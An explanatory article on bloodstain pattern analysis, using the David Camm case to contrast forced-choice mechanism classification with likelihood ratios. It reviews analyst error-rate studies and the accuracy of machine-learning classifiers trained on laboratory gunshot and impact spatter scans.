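# Classification and likelihood ratios for bloodstain patterns, and the problem of forced choice among trained categories

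## What is asked about a bloodstain pattern, and what forms can the answer take?

Bloodstain pattern analysis is the branch of forensic science that tries to work out what physical event caused a set of bloodstains from their size, shape and arrangement. Analysts call that event the mechanism, and it may be a blow, a swung weapon, a gunshot, a cough or a bloody hand touching a sleeve. Courts have admitted expert testimony on bloodstain patterns for more than 150 years, according to *Accuracy and reproducibility of conclusions by forensic bloodstain pattern analysts* (Hicklin, Winer and colleagues, 2021). More recently, statisticians have written computer programs to do the same job. Both analysts and programs usually answer with the name of a mechanism, but some statisticians prefer a number that compares how well two explanations account for the stains. The two kinds of answer can lead a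 court to different conclusions when the true mechanism is not among those considered.

### The Camm case

On the evening of 28 September 2000, David Camm, a former Indiana state trooper, reported finding his wife Kimberly and their children, Brad, seven, and Jill, five, shot in the garage of their home. He said he had come back from playing basketball at a nearby church, thought Brad might still be alive, reached over Jill to lift him out of the family's car and tried to revive him. Police showed Camm's T-shirt to a bloodstain expert, who interpreted some droplets on one corner as spatter from a gunshot. The State charged Camm with murder three days after the killings. Laboratory work later confirmed that the droplets were Jill's blood, according to *David Camm v. State of Indiana* (Barnes, 2004), the ruling on Camm's first appeal.

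The defence counted "eight tiny" stains. At the second trial, in 2006, five experts for the State testified that some of the stains on the shirt were high-velocity impact spatter, an older term for the fine mist that a gunshot can throw out. Four experts for the defence testified that every stain was transfer, meaning blood that rubbed off the victims when Camm touched them. The State accepted that some of the blood on his clothing was transfer, so the two sides disagreed only about the rest. In *David R. Camm v. State of Indiana*, Dickson (2009), writing for the Indiana Supreme Court, called the dispute "a classic battle of the experts" and thought it a proper matter for the jury.

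Juries convicted Camm in 2002 and 2006, but appeal courts reversed both verdicts on grounds other than the stains. The first jury had heard extensive testimony about Camm's affairs. At the second trial, jurors heard speculation that he had molested his daughter, and a statement by his wife that the court should have excluded. Between the two trials, DNA on a sweatshirt from the garage led investigators to Charles Boney, whom a separate jury convicted of the murders. A third jury acquitted Camm on 24 October 2013, after he had spent 13 years in custody, according to *David R. Camm v. Stanley O. Faith, et al* (Sykes, 2019), a ruling on the lawsuit he later brought.

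The acquittal does not establish what made the stains, because a juror could have voted to acquit without deciding the question that divided the nine experts of 2006. WDRB (2013), a local television station that covered the third trial, reported that the defence also gave jurors a reason to reject both readings, which was that there might be too few stains for anyone to tell where they had come from. One defence witness put the evidence "on the edge of reliability" for that reason. The prosecutor pointed out that Camm could have transfer stains on his shirt and still be guilty.

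Suppose someone had given the shirt to a computer program. Zou and Stern (2022), in *Towards a Likelihood Ratio Approach for Bloodstain Pattern Analysis*, describe earlier programs trained to distinguish two mechanisms, in one case gunshot and blunt impact. Such a program could only have classified the stains as a gunshot pattern or a blow pattern, and either answer would have contradicted the defence's explanation, transfer. If the output had been gunshot, a jury might well have taken it as support for the prosecution, although the program had never compared gunshot with transfer.

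### How the patterns form, and why several look alike

Bloodstain pattern analysis addresses what happened, whereas DNA analysis and fingerprint comparison mostly address who was involved. Hicklin and colleagues give as examples whether a death was suicide or homicide and whether the blood fits a claim of self-defence. In the Camm case, DNA analysis established whose blood was on the shirt but did not help decide between the two sides' accounts, because both put Jill's blood there.

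What an analyst has to go on is mostly geometry. A drop that lands squarely on a flat surface leaves a roughly circular stain, and one that arrives at a slant leaves an ellipse. If α is the angle between the drop's path and the surface, then

sin α = width of the stain ÷ length of the stain,

so a stain twice as long as it is wide points to an angle of about 30 degrees. The long axis gives the line along which the drop was travelling. With many stains, an analyst can ask whether the drops all came from one place, or left a moving source one after another, or perhaps never flew at all.

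An impact pattern arises when an object strikes liquid blood and drives drops outwards from roughly one spot. The stains radiate from there, rounder near the centre and more elongated further out. The laboratory impact patterns that Zou and Stern analysed were made either by dropping a metal weight into about a millilitre of pig's blood, to imitate a foot in a puddle, or by hitting blood on a hockey puck with a thin wooden rod, to imitate a beating. Gunshot backspatter is blood that flies back towards the gun when a bullet enters the body. To produce the backspatter samples, experimenters shot blood-filled foam with handguns and rifles and caught the drops on a wall between the foam and the gun. The AAFS Standards Board's *Terms and Definitions in Bloodstain Pattern Analysis* (2017), the American vocabulary for the field, defines "impact pattern" broadly enough to include gunshots, while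 the computer studies reserve "impact" for blunt blows and treat gunshots separately.

Cast-off patterns come from blood on a moving object, typically a weapon in mid-swing. eCampusOntario's *Pattern Types* explains that the drops leave at a tangent to the object's path. They leave over time rather than all at once, so the stains tend to lie along a line or an arc. *Bloodstain classification methods* (Hook, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2024) summarises experiments from 1982 in which the first stains of a cast-off trail were round and the later ones progressively longer, as the drops met the surface at sharper angles.

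An expirated pattern forms when air forces blood out of the nose, the mouth or a wound. Mucus or bubbles in the stains can indicate this origin. A drip stain forms when a drop of blood falls under gravity alone. When a drop or a larger volume of blood hits a surface, it can throw off smaller drops, which leave satellite stains around the parent stain. A transfer stain forms when something bloody touches something else.

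Several of these are hard to tell apart because quite different events can set blood moving in much the same way. Hook and colleagues put impact and expirated patterns in one group, since in both a force disperses blood from a point. A cough and a blow can each produce a spray of small stains that spread from a centre, and the bubbles that would settle the matter may not be there. For the study by Hicklin and colleagues, one of the researchers coughed blood onto cardboard. Of the 43 analysts asked about it, 16 classified it definitively as an impact pattern, 23 would not rule impact out, and only four excluded it. Another sample came from a real case in which a victim had been shot in a kitchen and the blood had run through the floor, down a rafter and onto the basement floor below. Fifteen of 43 analysts called those drips definitively impact. Satellite stains, which are also small and scattered,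 drew the same wrong answer fairly often. (Across the whole study, about one classification in nine contradicted the known cause.)

Camm's shirt was an extreme case of this problem. It had eight dots of blood, each less than a millimetre across, which left very little shape or arrangement to measure. At the third trial, the defence suggested that he had brushed against Jill's bloody hair while reaching for his son.

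This is a reason to separate describing a pattern from inferring its cause, which analysts often do together. Hook and colleagues distinguish a descriptive level of classification, which covers what anyone can see in the pattern, from a mechanistic level, at which an expert infers how the pattern formed. Rodney Englert, an analyst for the prosecution, moved from the first level to the second in his testimony at the third trial, which WDRB (2013) also covered. He described "pencil-dot-type" stains, smaller than a millimetre, that penetrated the weave of the shirt. Another analyst could check this description with a microscope. Englert then said that the stains were consistent with high-velocity spatter, an inference that other experts at the trials rejected.

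Nearly every pattern name in the AAFS Standards Board's list refers to a cause, so an analyst who writes "cast-off pattern" in the notes has already drawn a conclusion about the cause. In a later article, also titled *Bloodstain classification methods*, Hook, Fieldhouse and colleagues surveyed 79 people who work in the field. Of the 52 who explained why they used their classification method, only six mentioned the physical features of the stains. Hook and colleagues took this as a sign that classification has become blurred with reconstruction, the later task of working out the events.

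The AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Methodology in Bloodstain Pattern Analysis*, a draft that was open for comment until October 2026, would require analysts to document the size, shape, distribution and location of the stains first, then classify the pattern from those features and note every mechanism they cannot exclude. They would use information from outside the pattern only after that. If the pathologist found no gunshot injury, the analyst would rule out backspatter; if there was blood in the victim's airways, the analyst would have to consider expiration. This seems a sensible way to handle mechanisms that produce similar patterns, since the analyst can keep several of them after classification, but it depends on the analyst having thought of the right one.

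### A category or a likelihood ratio

Most conclusions still name one mechanism, such as "this is impact spatter". A program that gives answers of this form is a classifier: a rule, learned from labelled examples, that assigns a category to each new pattern. The mechanisms in its examples are its trained categories. Unlike a human analyst, who can say "I can't tell", a classifier of the usual kind puts every pattern into one of these categories, including patterns that some other mechanism produced. Zou and Stern regard this as a significant limitation.

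The alternative that they explore starts from two propositions, statements about what happened that the parties to a case might put forward. For the Camm case they suggest gunshot and transfer. Call the first H₁ and the second H₂, and let E stand for the findings, here the stains. The likelihood ratio, or LR, is

LR = P(E | H₁) ÷ P(E | H₂).

The vertical bar means "given", so the top line is the probability of finding such stains if a gunshot produced them, and the bottom line is the probability if transfer did. (For continuous measurements, such as average stain size, probability densities replace probabilities.) An LR above 1 means that the findings favour H₁ over H₂, and an LR below 1 means the reverse. Forensic scientists have tried the approach on DNA, fingerprints, firearms and handwriting, usually to ask whether a trace and a reference sample share a source. A bloodstain pattern has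 no reference sample to match, so the propositions concern mechanisms, and the two probabilities have to come from a statistical model of the patterns that each mechanism tends to leave.

The LR does not give the probability that a gunshot produced the stains. For that one also needs to know how probable each proposition was before anyone looked at them. This is the prior probability, and the probability after taking the findings into account is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two:

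P(H₁ | E) = P(E | H₁) × P(H₁) ÷ P(E).

The same holds for H₂. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E), the overall probability of the findings, and leaves the rule in its odds form:

P(H₁ | E) ÷ P(H₂ | E) = LR × P(H₁) ÷ P(H₂),

or, in words, posterior odds = LR × prior odds.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the other evidence in a case makes transfer four times as probable as gunshot, so the prior odds on gunshot are 1 to 4. Suppose also that stains like these appear on 40% of shirts that were close to a gunshot and on 2% of shirts that touched a bleeding victim. The LR is 0.40 ÷ 0.02 = 20, and the posterior odds are 20 × 1/4, or 5 to 1 in favour of gunshot. Counting shirts gives the same result. Out of 500 shirts from cases with these prior odds, 100 would have been close to a gunshot and 400 would have touched a bleeding victim. Stains like these would appear on 40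 of the first group and 8 of the second, a ratio of 5 to 1.

An LR of 20 multiplies the prior odds of gunshot against transfer by 20, whatever those odds were. Gunshot is then 20 times as probable as transfer only if the two were equally probable before the findings were considered. With prior odds of 1 to 100, the posterior odds are 1 to 5, and transfer is still five times as probable as gunshot. As Zou and Stern point out, an LR greater than 1 does not show that H₁ is more probable than H₂.

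Statisticians call the underlying mistake transposing the conditional, because it swaps P(E | H) for P(H | E). In the invented case, eight of the 48 shirts with such stains got them from touching a victim, so the probability that the stains on this shirt came from touching a victim is about 17%. It is easy to answer 2% instead, but that is the proportion of shirts with such stains among those that touched a victim. The 17% is correct only if gunshot and transfer are the only possible explanations. The odds form of the rule does not require this, so 5 to 1 remains a correct comparison of the two even if a third explanation is possible, although each is then less probable than the odds alone would suggest.

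The prior odds come from the rest of the case. In the account most favourable to Camm, which Sykes had to adopt, ten other players could place him at the gym from around 7 to 9:25 that evening. A juror who believed them would start with lower odds that he had stood near a gunshot. The LR for the stains would stay the same, because his alibi does not affect how often a gunshot leaves such marks on a shirt. An expert who testifies "this is backspatter" is making a claim about the cause given the stains. That claim depends on the prior probability of a gunshot, which the expert has assumed, usually without telling the jury what it was.

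## How often do human analysts name the wrong mechanism?

Casework cannot show how often analysts name the wrong mechanism, because the true cause of a pattern at a crime scene is seldom certain. Researchers instead make patterns themselves and ask analysts what caused them. The US National Institute of Justice has funded three substantial tests of this kind. Two covered a range of mechanisms and had overall error rates between 11% and 23%. The third concentrated on gunshots and blows, and its analysts were wrong on 0.2% of gunshot responses and 38% of blow responses. In all three tests, analysts could decline to name a mechanism.

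### One prompt for each category

Hicklin and colleagues showed photographs of 192 patterns to 75 practising analysts from 14 countries, 83% of whom had testified in court. The research team had made 123 of the patterns, and the other 69 came from real cases. An analyst who finished the test saw 150 of the 192 patterns and wrote a short free-text conclusion for 30 of those. The other 120 came with about four prompts each, and each prompt named one category, such as "impact" or "drip". The analyst answered every prompt separately with "definitive", "included" or "excluded", where "included" meant that the support was too weak for either of the other answers. Some patterns also came with questions about the events, such as whether the victim had been standing, which the analyst answered with "yes", "possible" or "no". The analysts gave 33,005 multiple-choice responses, 27,038 of them to the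 category prompts.

Analysts were wrong in 11.2% of the 11,634 category responses that the researchers could check. A response counted as wrong if it was "definitive" for a category that did not fit the known cause or "excluded" for one that did. "Included" never counted as an error, because the field has no agreed rule for how much support a firm answer needs. When the prompt named the true category, 52.8% of responses were "definitive" and 15.2% were "excluded". The free-text conclusions are closer to what an analyst writes in a case. Of the 1,052 that the researchers could check, 4.8% contradicted the known cause entirely and another 11.2% mixed correct and incorrect statements.

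The researchers also compared analysts' responses to the same prompt, which was possible even for the casework patterns. Two analysts gave the same answer 54.6% of the time and opposite answers 7.8% of the time. A second opinion therefore doesn't reliably catch errors. When one analyst wrongly answered "definitive", a second made the same mistake 17.7% of the time, and when one wrongly answered "excluded", a second did so 34.1% of the time. Larger groups did much better. The majority contradicted the known cause on only nine of 392 category prompts, but few cases have thirty analysts available.

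Some of these errors are disagreements about words. When analysts were asked whether a single fallen drop was "spatter", 42 of 105 responses were "definitive" and 46 were "excluded", although the analysts presumably agreed that a drop had fallen. They called a splash pattern a drip pattern in about a third of responses. Analysts on the research team picked out the prompts where an error would be highly consequential in a real case, to limit the effect of such disputes. The error rate on those category prompts was still 9.0%, so I don't think vocabulary explains most of the errors.

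Classifying the coughed blood on cardboard as impact was a plainer mistake. The 16 analysts who answered "definitive" to "impact" did not have to choose between impact and expiration, because each category had its own prompt and they could have answered "included". About 30% of responses to satellite stains were also wrongly "definitive" for impact. In a real case, that error could lead to blood that dripped onto a floor being mistaken for evidence of a beating.

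Any trained analyst knows that coughing and dripping can produce bloodstains, so being free to name any mechanism does not stop people from choosing a familiar but wrong one. A program that has to pick from a short list can also go wrong because the correct mechanism is missing, but adding it to the list would not help much if the patterns look alike.

### Which mechanisms analysts confuse

In *Reliability Assessment of Current Methods in Bloodstain Pattern Analysis* (2014), Laber, Kish and colleagues gave 27 analysts real stained surfaces instead of photographs. Each analyst had at least 80 hours of training, five years of casework and experience as an expert witness. The researchers put bloodstains on painted board, wallpaper and chipboard. They made impact patterns with a hammer, cast-off patterns by swinging a wrench or knife, expirated patterns by blowing or coughing, and gunshot patterns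 by shooting a blood-soaked sponge.

Each analyst answered twice for every pattern. On the first form, they chose the single best name from a list of 16, or "can't identify one best pattern". Analysts declined to choose in 53% of cases, and when they did choose they were right only 56% of the time. The second form was modelled on a court report. Analysts could list every mechanism that might account for the stains, or state that they could not say that any would. The researchers marked a list as correct if it included the true mechanism. Of 413 responses, 69.5% were correct, 13.1% were wrong and 17.4% were inconclusive. Only 22% of responses listed only the true mechanism.

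When analysts named only one mechanism on the second form, they were right for 95% of cast-off patterns and 91% of expirated ones, but for only 48% of impact patterns and 47% of gunshot patterns. When they misnamed an impact pattern, they usually called it cast-off. Laber and colleagues point out that many of their impact patterns happened to fall in a narrow band, as cast-off trails do. When analysts misnamed a gunshot pattern, they usually called it impact, perhaps because some of the gunshot patterns lacked the very fine mist that analysts expect from a bullet.

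Expirated patterns had the lowest error rate on these surfaces, 4%, even though many of the analysts in the photographic test misclassified coughed blood. The likely reason is that most of the expirated patterns here contained visible mucus strands and air bubbles. Those signs were apparently not evident in a companion test on trousers, where the error rate for expirated patterns was 16%.

In the trouser test, 30 analysts gave 321 responses, and 23.4% were wrong. The researchers made the transfer patterns by touching the fabric with a bloody wig. Analysts misclassified transfer patterns 12 times, always as some kind of spatter. They misclassified spatter patterns 63 times, but only three times as transfer. The reported error rates imply that analysts mistook transfer for spatter about 18% of the time and spatter for transfer about 1% of the time. In a dispute like the one over David Camm's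 shirt, mistaking transfer for spatter would favour the prosecution.

Every pattern also came with a short case story. In one, a club owner said that a dead man had been coughing up blood near a stained door. Some stories pointed to the true mechanism, some pointed to a false one and some were neutral. On the hard surfaces the error rate was 8% with a helpful story, 11% with a neutral one and 20% with a misleading one. Misled analysts were also less likely to answer "inconclusive" than those with a neutral story. Sparse patterns and the busy grain of chipboard had a different effect: analysts gave more inconclusive answers, and their error rate hardly changed. The option to abstain seems to have protected them from poor evidence but not from a misleading account of the case. (On trousers, a misleading story raised the error rate less, from 26% to 30%.)

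### Gunshots and blows

In *Quantitative Analysis of High Velocity Bloodstain Patterns*, Ristenpart, Tulleners and colleagues (2013) ran a double-blind test with ten experienced analysts and ten students who had about three hours of training. The researchers struck blood-soaked sponges with a bat, a crowbar or a hammer, or shot them with handguns, and collected the spatter on paper. For the shootings, the paper stood behind the sponge, so it caught forward spatter, which travels in the same direction as the bullet. The results may not carry over to backspatter. A black circle on every sheet hid whether there was a bullet hole.

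The participants saw 100 sheets without case information. The nine possible answers were "definitely" or "probably" for each of four categories, and "insufficient information / impossible to make a determination". The categories were high velocity (typically a gunshot), medium velocity (typically a blunt instrument), dripped or splashed, and cast-off.

For gunshots, 86% of the analysts' 480 responses were right, 14% were "insufficient information" and one (0.21%) was wrong. For blows, 41% of 370 responses were right, 21% were "insufficient information" and 38% (37% in the abstract) were wrong. Most of the wrong answers were "high velocity". The students' error rate on blows was slightly lower, at 34%, and Ristenpart and colleagues found no significant link between experience and accuracy.

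Small drops seem to have caused many of the errors. Air resistance slows them quickly, so they reach a surface only if it is close, and nearly all the badly judged blows had landed within 30 centimetres of the paper. Among the patterns made at that range, participants did worse on those with smaller stains. The test also included unannounced rotated copies of four blow patterns, and participants put the copy in a different category from the original on 24 of 80 occasions.

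Analysts in this test rarely mistook a gunshot pattern for something else, and in that sense Ristenpart and colleagues are right to conclude that gunshot patterns are readily identifiable. But a court hears the analyst's answer and has to infer the cause from it. About 413 of the "gunshot" answers were for real gunshots and between 71 and 141 were for blows, so between 15% and 25% of "gunshot" answers were wrong, even though the set contained more gunshots than blows.

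Analysts answered "gunshot" for 86% of gunshots and for between 19% and 38% of blows, so that answer has a likelihood ratio of only about 2 to 5 in favour of a gunshot over a blow. They answered "blow" for 41% of blows and 0.2% of gunshots, a ratio of nearly 200 in favour of a blow, although the 0.2% comes from a single response. On these figures, "blow" is much stronger evidence than "gunshot", as long as those are the only two possibilities.

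Nine of the sheets show why that condition matters. An experimenter made them by dipping a gloved hand in blood and flicking the fingers at the paper. This is technically cast-off, but not the usual kind at a crime scene, and the instructions gave a swung weapon as the typical example. Only 17% of the analysts' responses were "cast-off" and 21% were "insufficient information". The remaining 62% were "medium velocity" or "dripped or splashed", and nearly a quarter of all responses were "definitely" medium velocity. None of the students' responses was "insufficient information", and 96% were wrong.

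The flicked blood comes closest, of the patterns in the three tests, to a mechanism missing from the list, and most responses named a more familiar mechanism instead. The answer form may have contributed. It had no box for "something else", and "insufficient information" is an odd answer for a sheet covered in clear stains.

### What counts as an error

Dror (2025), in *Bloodstain Pattern Analysis (BPA)*, a review of the field's reliability, argues that the published error rates are probably too low, partly because of how inconclusive answers are treated. If all the inconclusive answers on hard surfaces in the test by Laber and colleagues were errors, the error rate would rise from 13.1% to 30.5%. Dror accepts that nobody can tell how many were errors, but notes that analysts tend to abstain on difficult patterns, where errors are more likely. Laber and colleagues view the same behaviour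 favourably, since growing more cautious as patterns get harder is "what the court would expect from a reliable method".

As an estimate of how often analysts name a wrong mechanism, 30.5% is too high because it counts abstentions as errors, and an analyst who abstains has not told a jury anything false. But 13.1% is too low, because its denominator includes responses that named no mechanism. The table shows how much the error rate depends on the scoring.

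| Test | Wrong, as a share of all responses | Wrong, as a share of responses that named a mechanism | Wrong or inconclusive, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laber and colleagues, hard surfaces | 13.1% | 15.9% | 30.5% |
| Laber and colleagues, trousers | 23.4% | 27.3% | 37.7% |
| Ristenpart and colleagues, gunshots | 0.2% | 0.2% | 14% |
| Ristenpart and colleagues, blows | 38% | 48% | 59% |

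The middle column of percentages is the relevant one for a juror listening to an expert who has named a mechanism. The last column is more useful to a police force deciding whether an examination is likely to settle the question. The scoring in the middle column is lenient for the two tests that accepted lists, because an answer that named four mechanisms counted as correct if one of them was true. On hard surfaces, about a quarter of the court-style answers that named a single mechanism were wrong.

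Scoring also affects how individual analysts compare. One participant in the study by Hicklin and colleagues was wrong on only 4% of prompts but gave indeterminate answers to 80%. Another was wrong on 32% and almost never hedged. Error rate alone favors the first analyst, even though an investigator would have learned little from most of that person's answers.

Dror also doubts that the tests resemble casework. Participants knew they were being tested, and the surfaces were often cleaner and simpler than those at a crime scene, so the measured error rates could be too low. In a 2017 study, analysts misclassified 32% of wipes and swipes, which are two kinds of smear. According to the review, the rates could instead be too high, for example if the test patterns were harder than real ones or if laboratories use blind peer review. In a survey after the test by Hicklin and colleagues, 72% of respondents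 thought its patterns were about as hard as casework, and 23% thought they were harder.

Dror also claims that analysts make more errors when they reconstruct events than when they classify patterns. Hicklin and colleagues asked analysts questions that often concerned reconstruction, and the error rate was 11.0%, almost the same as for classification. But analysts hedged more often on the questions (43.8%) than on classification (30.1%), so the comparison again depends on how one scores a hedge. Hicklin and colleagues warn against applying their rates to casework, where analysts have more than photographs to work from and a colleague may review the conclusion.

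The choice of mechanisms to test can affect the error rate as much as any of these factors. Dror attributes the higher error rate on trousers to the difficulty of fabric, but the trouser test also included satellite stains from dripping blood, which the hard-surface test did not. Analysts got 59% of those stains wrong. The error rates for the other four mechanisms on trousers were 8% for impact, 14% for cast-off, 16% for expirated and 18% for transfer. These average 14%, close to the 13.1% on hard surfaces, so most of the gap between the two tests may come from the added mechanism.

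## How do computer classifiers sort bloodstain patterns, and how accurate are they?

One attraction of a computer classifier is that it gives the same image the same category every time, whereas participants in the test by Ristenpart and colleagues often changed their answer when a sheet came back rotated. Most classifiers first measure the stains in an image and condense the measurements into a list of features, then assign a mechanism using a rule learned from patterns of known cause. The best classifiers get between 86% and 100% right on laboratory patterns much like their training examples. Researchers who tried images from other laboratories got about 50% right, though on very few images. None of the tests included a mechanism that was missing from the training examples.

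### From a scan to a list of features

Li and Shen (2025) describe the first stage in *From Images to Detection*. They convert a scan of a stained white board to greyscale, which gives every pixel a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The program subtracts each value from 255, making the blood bright and the board dark, and then counts pixels above a threshold as blood and the rest as background. Blood pixels that touch at an edge or a corner belong to the same region, and each region counts as one stain, so two overlapping stains are counted as one. The program found between 150 and 95,921 stains per pattern, with an average of 16,725.

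It then fits an ellipse to each region by matching how far the pixels spread in each direction. The short and long axes of the ellipse stand in for the width and length of the stain in the usual formula for the impact angle:

α = arcsin(minor axis ÷ major axis).

At the scans' resolution of 600 dots per inch, a pixel is about 0.042 mm across, so a stain whose ellipse is 40 pixels long and 24 wide measures roughly 1.7 by 1.0 mm. Its width is 0.6 of its length, which gives an estimated impact angle of arcsin 0.6, or about 37 degrees. If the threshold makes the stain one pixel too wide, the estimate only rises to 39 degrees. But for a stain of the same shape that is 10 pixels long and 6 wide, an extra pixel of width raises it to 44 degrees. Nearly round stains are sensitive even when they are large. The estimate is 90 degrees for a stain of 40 by 40 pixels and 77 degrees for one of 40 by 39.

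A drop that lands at a slant often leaves a tail, which makes the fitted ellipse too long. Li and Shen therefore compute a second version of the angle after multiplying the length by the ratio of the stain's area to its ellipse's area. If the larger stain above had 90% of its ellipse's area, its length would shrink from 40 pixels to 36 and the angle would rise to 42 degrees. They also discard stains that are nearly round, very elongated or badly dented, and stains with holes, which are often several stains run together.

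The program then reduces the remaining ellipses, usually thousands, to a short list of numbers called features. Li and Shen use 48 features per pattern. Some are counts and averages, such as the number of stains or their mean area. Others describe where the stains lie. To calculate these, the program draws rings 2.5 cm wide around the centre of the pattern and computes, for example, what share of the stains in certain rings are larger than a circle of radius 0.1 mm. Angles need different arithmetic because the ordinary average of 10 and 350 degrees is 180 degrees, which is opposite the correct average of 0. Li and Shen borrowed methods for this from Zou and Stern.

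Zou and Stern point out that replacing a pattern with features inevitably loses information. The procedure also depends on finding the stains. A threshold works well for dark blood on white board, but blood on a dark carpet or a patterned shirt would be harder to separate from the background. The program described in *An automated method for the generation of bloodstain pattern metrics*, which measures features such as stain density and how closely the stains follow a line, also needs a plain background.

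In the second stage, researchers train a learning algorithm on the features of patterns whose cause they know, then test the resulting rule on patterns they held back. Accuracy on the training patterns alone would mean little, because a flexible enough rule can reproduce their labels and still fail on other patterns.

### The public data sets

Research on telling gunshots from blows relies heavily on two sets of scans from Iowa State University. *A data set of bloodstain patterns for teaching and research* (Attinger, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes 61 impact patterns made with the falling weight and the rod and hockey puck mentioned earlier. The weight or rod struck the blood at 2.4 to 7.8 metres per second, and the board that caught the drops stood 30 cm to about 2 m away.

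A companion article, also titled *A data set of bloodstain patterns for teaching and research* (Attinger, Liu and colleagues, 2018), covers 68 gunshot backspatter patterns. Bullets travelling at 285 to 987 metres per second hit either a blood-soaked foam or sponge, or a blood-filled cavity cut into foam board and sealed with tape. Most of the boards that collected the spatter stood upright 10 to 120 cm from the blood. For most shots, the researchers put a fibreboard plate with a hole for the bullet between the gun and the blood to hold back muzzle gases, which can disturb the droplets.

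In both sets the blood came from pigs and contained an anticoagulant, the air was still, and nearly all the drops landed on flat, smooth poster board. The researchers let the boards dry and scanned them on a flatbed scanner, which avoids the distortion caused by photographing a wall at an angle. These choices make the experiments repeatable but leave out much of what varies at a crime scene. According to *Authors' Response to Commentary* (Attinger, Liu and De Brabanter, 2020), a commentary by A. Keten on later work with these patterns argued for considering evaporation and clotting. Zou and Stern, who used the same scans, add that each experimental setting has only a few patterns, and they do not consider the data very representative of real scenes.

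Training a classifier on the two sets together raises another problem, because they differ in more than mechanism. The blows usually landed on about one millilitre of blood, while the sponges used for some of the gunshots held about 175 millilitres. More blood can produce more stains, and the number of stains is one of Li and Shen's features, so a classifier could get good results partly by detecting which apparatus was used. It is hard to say how much this matters, because nobody has settled how best to imitate a gunshot wound. Other researchers have shot calves' heads and a blood-filled human cadaver.

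### Impact or cast-off, gunshot or blow

Two studies established the approach, each with two trained categories. Arthur, Hoogenboom and colleagues (2018), in *An automated approach to the classification of impact spatter*, trained a classifier to separate impact patterns from cast-off patterns. An automated search first picked the combination of features that best distinguished the two. The classifier was a quadratic discriminant, which in its standard form gives each category k the score

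ln πₖ − ½ ln|Σₖ| − ½ (x − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (x − μₖ)

and chooses the category with the higher score. Here x is the list of features for the new pattern, μₖ is the average list for category k, and Σₖ is a matrix that records how much the features vary in that category and how they vary together. The weight πₖ allows for one category being more common than the other. The last term is a penalty for being far from the category's average, and the penalty is smaller in directions where patterns of that category naturally vary a lot.

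The classifier made no errors on its training patterns and had an error rate of 2% on a separate set of patterns on paint and wallpaper. The 2% figure is much more informative because both the patterns and the surfaces were new. The analysts tested by Laber and colleagues often mistook impact patterns for cast-off, but they chose from a much longer list of mechanisms, so their error rate cannot be compared directly with the classifier's. Arthur and colleagues wanted the system tested on a wider range of patterns.

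Liu, Attinger and De Brabanter (2020), in *Automatic Classification of Bloodstain Patterns Caused by Gunshot and Blunt Impact*, used a random forest to distinguish gunshots from blows in 94 patterns from the public data. A random forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a pattern's features, such as whether the mean stain area is below some value, and then assigns the pattern to a category. The trees differ because each is trained on a random sample of the patterns, and each test is chosen from a random subset of the features. The forest assigns the pattern to the category with the most votes from the trees.

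The classifier's accuracy was 99% when the board was 30 cm from the blood, 93% at 60 cm and 86% at 120 cm. Air resistance is a plausible reason for the decline, because it could stop the smallest droplets from reaching a distant board. A gunshot produces smaller stains on average than a blow, so losing those droplets would make the two kinds of pattern more alike. In casework, the distance may be one of the things investigators are trying to find out, so they may not know which accuracy applies.

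Liu and colleagues also tested the classifier on ten additional backspatter patterns for which muzzle gases could reach the droplets. In the main experiments, a fibreboard plate had blocked these gases. They found that the gases can reduce accuracy, even though the patterns still came from a trained category, gunshot. There is usually no such plate when someone is shot at close range, so the results for shots with the gases blocked probably overstate the classifier's accuracy in those cases.

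### Better results on the same scans, worse ones elsewhere

Li and Shen returned to the public scans with the same two trained categories and a different kind of classifier. After dropping scans in which the program could not detect at least two stains, they had 65 gunshot and 49 impact patterns. Their best method was XGBoost, a program for boosted trees. Unlike the trees of a random forest, which learn separately, boosted trees learn one after another, and each new tree tries to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. Every tree adds a small amount to a running score s, and the estimated probability of a gunshot is

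P(gunshot) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ).

One question in their example tree is which ring around the centre contains the most stains. If it is among the first 30 rings, the pattern gets a score of about −0.046, and otherwise about +0.097. On their own, these scores would correspond to gunshot probabilities of 49% and 52%, with the remaining probability assigned to impact. A confident answer therefore needs many trees that favour the same pattern type.

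Li and Shen trained the classifier on three quarters of the patterns and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 20,000 random splits. Its average accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 57% for always answering "gunshot". Random forests were slightly less accurate, at about 90%. A quadratic discriminant was only 40% to 65% accurate, even though the method had worked very well for Arthur and colleagues. The number of features may explain the difference. With all 48, the matrix Σₖ contains 1,176 separate quantities, and the classifier would have to estimate them for blows from about 37 training patterns.

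In Li and Shen's overall comparison, boosted trees surpassed every earlier model on these images, including the forest by Liu and colleagues, which they list at 86.1%. At short range the older forest scored higher, with 99% at 30 cm, while the boosted trees averaged 93.4% for patterns within that distance. The two studies did not use exactly the same patterns, and the samples were small, so the ranking is not reliable. Each of Li and Shen's test sets held about 29 patterns, so a single error changed the accuracy by more than three percentage points. Repeating the split thousands of times averages out the chance differences between splits, but it does not add any patterns, and patterns from the same rigs still appear in both the training and test sets.

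The features that mattered most give a further reason for caution. Mean stain area ranked first, which fits the physics. Shade, or how dark a stain is, also ranked high. Li and Shen had included it partly because gunshots often reach internal organs, whose blood might differ in colour from blood near the skin. That cannot be why it helped here, since all the blood in these experiments had been drawn from pigs beforehand. Shade may reflect how thickly the blood lay on the board, or some difference between the two sets of experiments. Shade can also vary when the mechanism stays the same. In *Unsupervised machine learning for the detection and interpretation of key features*, Pachong, Alavi and colleagues (2025) analysed 398 laboratory drip patterns and found that mean intensity, a measure of shade, was one of the three features that best distinguished them from one another.

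Li and Shen then tested their classifiers on images from two earlier studies by other researchers. Every classifier's accuracy fell to around 50% on both sets, which is no better than guessing at random between two categories.

The outside test was small, however. One of its two sets, from Arthur and colleagues, had only two patterns, and Li and Shen do not give the size of the other. A classifier that was right 93% of the time would still get at least one of two patterns wrong about 14% of the time. All the outside images were also impact patterns, so the test did not measure how well the classifiers handle gunshot patterns from another laboratory. The result suggests that accuracy may drop on images from other laboratories, but 50% is not a reliable estimate of accuracy in casework.

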